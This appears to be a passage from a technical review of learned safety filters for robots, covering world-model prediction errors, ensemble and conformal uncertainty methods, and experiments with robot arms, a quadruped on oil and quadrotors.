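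Both filters were about equally safe, but the camera-only filter had to block most harmless pours because it could hardly distinguish the two bottles.

Missing information can also prevent a filter from finding the right response. In a second task, an arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. Kim and colleagues then trained a model that takes only ordinary camera images as input but also predicts infrared images. With this model, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary.

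Sometimes the encoder discards information about a danger that the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) proposed a way to measure the effect of this loss. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps that share a cell with at least one dangerous step.

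Suppose 100 safe steps are spread evenly over ten cells, and four of these cells also contain dangerous steps. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all four cells to block every dangerous step, so it also refuses their 40 safe steps. The overlap, here 40%, is therefore the smallest share of safe steps such a filter can refuse while blocking every recorded dangerous step.

Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner had to push a ball to a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. One filter used the latent state of the planner's world model, and another used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The researchers calibrated both on dangerous actions so that each would accept about 2% of them.

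| Measure | Planner's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 72% |
| Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the danger | 15% | 3% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. Training the planner's own world model with added safety labels did not help, and that version reached only 32% of the goals.

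The planner's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter based on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It still met the 2% limit on misses across all dangerous actions, but it missed 15% of those in which the block was the danger.

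## When the learned model is wrong and confident: a car on a slippery patch

The planner's filter in Mootz and colleagues' maze missed dangers because its latent state left out the block. A filter can also fail when the camera captures everything that matters but the world model mispredicts what happens next. Cao and Bansal studied this second kind of failure in *When World Models Lie* (September 2026), using a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch.

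### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

Cao and Bansal trained the car's world model on 1,500 trajectories recorded without a slippery patch. They then added a patch on which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. If the model predicts 10 centimetres per step, the car covers 15, and after four steps it is 20 centimetres further than it would be at normal speed.

The car hit an obstacle with each of three earlier safety filters. Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter could not adjust, so it kept using safety values learned at the normal speed. UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, is meant to catch unreliable predictions by detecting disagreement within an ensemble of networks, but here the networks agreed.

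The networks had all learned from the same trajectories, in which a given steering command always moved the car the same distance. If two networks both predict 10 centimetres, the gap between them is zero and so is the uncertainty score, even if the car moves 15. The score depends only on the car's current latent state and its action, and neither was unusual on the slippery patch. The patch changed only how far the car moved, which the score doesn't take into account.

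The car reached the patch at step 10. UNISafe's score barely changed and stayed below its threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the floor.

An ensemble can also become overconfident during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) had world models of the same family predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's uncertainty started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states. Meanwhile, the gap between the predicted and true body positions kept growing.

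The likely cause is that the imagined sequences drifted towards states common in the training data, where the networks agree. The models also predicted higher rewards than the robots would have earned. Latent safety filters learn their safety values from imagined sequences, so the same drift could make a dangerous action look safe. On the slippery patch, though, the ensemble gave no warning even one step ahead.

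### A value function checked against itself

The third filter, ACoFi, doesn't use an ensemble. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, designed it to check whether a safety estimate still holds one step later. Before an action, the filter gives it a safety value Q. After the action, it computes a target from the new observation:

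R = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is the safety score of the old state, V(z′) is the learned safety value of the new state, and γ is a discount factor. The error is Q − R if that is positive, and zero otherwise. When errors grow, the filter requires a higher safety value before it accepts an action.

Suppose γ = 0.98, ℓ(z) = 0.8 and Q = 0.5. The car slides further than expected, but the value function V is 0.6 at its new position. This makes R = 0.604, which is above Q, so the error is zero. The new position is a real observation, but its value is based on the car moving at its normal speed from there on. In Cao and Bansal's test, the error stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the patch, so the filter did not become more cautious.

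Huriot and colleagues had reported better results with a similar car whose speed varied at random between zero and twice the normal speed. Over 16 runs, the car averaged 2.0 steps per run below the safety threshold with ACoFi and 3.8 with a fixed switching rule. But the random variations average out to the normal speed, whereas the slippery patch always adds 50%. They also used the learned value function to count unsafe steps, so the count would miss some violations if that function were overconfident.

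### Judging an action by the worst plausible state

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures how wrong the world model has recently been:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. After the action, the encoder infers the actual latent state from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
3. The filter adds this error to a list and chooses a radius that covers most of the errors on it.
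4. For the next proposed action, the filter searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and the value can fall by at most 1 per unit of latent distance. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest possible value is 0.5, so the action goes ahead. With a radius of 0.5, it is 0.1, so the fallback policy takes over.

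The radius has an upper limit, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. At the start of a run, when the list is short, the filter uses this maximum. On the patch, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The car experiment is a demonstration and gives no failure rates.

A wider radius makes the filter more cautious, but the filter still evaluates every state in the set with the old value function, which assumes the normal speed. If the car overshoots by 5 centimetres per step, a radius equivalent to 5 centimetres covers the next step, but an escape that takes four steps could end 20 centimetres off.

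The comparison of predicted and inferred states also takes place in latent space, so it may miss a change in the world if the encoder discards the evidence, as the planner's encoder discarded the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. In Cao and Bansal's design, the encoder also receives the world model's prediction as an input, so the two states are not fully independent.

### What the conformal bound limits

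The filter sets its radius by *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Ordinary conformal prediction, as in UNISafe, fixes a threshold in advance. The adaptive version adjusts after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

A *miss* is a step on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. The variable err_t is 1 on a miss and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the target miss rate α and the step size λ. The radius at step t covers a fraction 1 − α_t of past errors.

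With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and each step without one raises it by 0.005. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row push α_t below zero, which makes the radius infinite. The radius can also grow before then, because the large errors are added to the list.

Over T steps, the observed miss rate satisfies

|observed rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

For 100 steps, the right-hand side is 0.95/5 = 0.19, so the observed rate is at most 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29. For 1,000 steps, the limit falls to 0.119. The bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if the floor changes halfway through.

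But the bound limits prediction errors, not collisions. A car could have 29 harmless misses in 100 steps, or a single miss on the step where it hits an obstacle, and still satisfy the bound. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the bound a "weaker guarantee" than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

The average also does not show when the misses occur. They are most likely just after a change, while the radius still reflects the earlier, smaller errors. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter periods, but these also cover how often misses occur rather than how much harm each one does.

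Capping the radius weakens the guarantee further. If a change makes every error larger than the maximum radius, every step is a miss, whatever the value of α_t. Cao and Bansal therefore prove a looser bound for the capped radius. With the settings they used for a simulated arm (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05), the miss rate over 100 steps is at most 0.47, with a probability of at least 95%. With the settings for their real arm, the bound is 0.62, with a probability of at least 75%.

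This looser bound assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it doesn't cover a car on its first slippery patch. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. Learning can also violate it. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fixed safety margin covered the model's error in anywhere from 0.3% to 95% of cases, depending on which trained policy was in control.

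### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With no added disturbance, the new filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the other filters. The latent safety filter sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

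The researchers then created a mismatch between the model and its observations by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or by supplying camera images that were two or four steps old. The new filter had the highest success rate under these conditions and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the latent safety filter.

UNISafe had even fewer failures but left many tasks unfinished. It kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy repeatedly took over until the arm stalled. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished. It pulled the arm back in time, but the task policy then had to resume from a position it had not trained for, as happened with the filtered arms in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Cao and Bansal consider an unfinished task less serious than a toppled vase because the arm can still try again.

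In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws made by people steering the arm. The researchers then replayed recorded throws with each of four filters: the new one, UNISafe, ACoFi and the latent safety filter. They tested each filter on 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all.

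| Condition | What happened to the failed throws |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters prevented a significant number of failures |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | The new filter and UNISafe prevented many; ACoFi and the latent safety filter prevented few |
| Camera images ten steps old | The new filter prevented the most; the next best prevented half as many |

At 15 steps per second, ten steps take two-thirds of a second. In one run with old images, UNISafe's networks agreed with one another throughout, even though the prediction error was high. With 20 failed throws per condition, the next best filter could have prevented at most ten failures there. Simpler filters may also be sensitive to delay. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tested six of them in simulation and found that late or noisy information about obstacles can change how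 safely the robot behaves.

The replays followed a fixed recording, so the arm could not stall as it had in simulation. They therefore provide little evidence of how often UNISafe or the new filter would leave a real task unfinished. None of the arm tests changed friction, load or motor strength.

### Warning time

Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive. Like the online check on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, it helps only if it detects the change while the robot can still recover.

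Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second towards a wall and steps onto a slippery patch, where it needs 1 metre to stop. If the filter takes half a second to react, the robot travels 0.5 metres before braking, so it can stop in time only if the patch begins at least 1.5 metres before the wall. If the patch begins 1.2 metres before the wall, the filter must react within 0.2 seconds to prevent a collision. If it begins 0.9 metres before the wall, the robot will hit the wall however quickly the filter reacts.

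A long run of accurate predictions makes a change in the floor more dangerous, because the radius shrinks to fit the small errors and the filter then leaves its smallest safety margin.

Some failures give no warning. If a gripper closes on an egg with an unusually thin shell, the robot gets its first evidence of the difference when the shell cracks. The prediction error is large, but it comes too late to save the egg. A reversible probe beforehand, such as a very light squeeze, might provide the evidence in time.

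The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise requires any system that switches to a safety controller to have a justified recoverable region and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

### Oil, loads and pulls

*One Filter to Deploy Them All*, from December 2024, describes a direct test of changed friction on a real robot. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to walk through a maze with an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. On the oily course, the robot collided in nine of ten trials with no filter, in eight with a learned filter that did not adapt, and in one with the adaptive filter. On the dry course, it collided once with the non-adaptive filter and never with the adaptive one.

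The researchers repeated the test with four other combinations of planner and walking controller. Across all five combinations, the robot collided in 48 of 50 trials on the oily course without a filter and in nine of 50 with the adaptive filter. On the dry course, it collided in one of 50 trials with the adaptive filter.

This filter uses a disturbance bound, as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did. It estimates drift by comparing the robot's position with the one a simple model predicts from two seconds earlier, then dividing the difference by two seconds. If the robot starts to drift at 0.4 metres per second, it is 0.2 metres off course after half a second, so the newest estimate of the drift is only 0.1 metres per second. According to the paper, this delay is unavoidable, and the robot may fail before the filter has adapted.

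In simulation, the researchers varied the floor's friction and the robot's load. Over 100 trials with one controller, the robot reached its goal 91% of the time with the adaptive filter and 40% without the disturbance estimate. These conditions were within the controller's training range, at its edge.

A filter that uses fewer past measurements can respond faster. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter for a real quadrotor that compares 250,000 possible sideways forces with only the last three measurements. In one experiment, a weight swung from a rope below the hovering quadrotor, so the force kept changing. The researchers could not run the same test with a filter based on a fixed model, because the quadrotor had already broken its safety limit with the weight attached.

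In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues changed friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity together. They drew these parameters from 0.3 to 1.7 during training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the final tests. Their shield estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and adds a margin set by conformal prediction. Across four simulated tasks, it balanced reward and safety better than six earlier methods, even though those methods received the true parameters.

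Their theorem also limits only the long-run average rate of safety violations. If a safe action is always available and the conformal margin fails 2% of the time, that rate is at most 2%, or about 20 violations in every 1,000 steps. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users rely on such guarantees when the dynamics are more extreme than those in the training data.

None of these experiments weakened a robot's motors, as MESA's test with a simulated runner did.

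When no warning is likely, designers can prepare the robot for a range of conditions. *MAGICS* (2024) describes a safety policy trained in simulation against an adversary, which was itself trained to make the robot fall by pulling it with up to 50 newtons of force. On a real Unitree Go2, the policy kept the robot upright for 25 seconds while a person pulled it from different directions with a peak force above 120 newtons.

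Chuang, Shah and colleagues prepared a robot hand in a similar way in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026). They varied friction, mass and motor properties in simulation, then added a filter that corrects the fingers' movements to avoid drops. On the real hand, when a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the hand had only a depth camera on its wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46.
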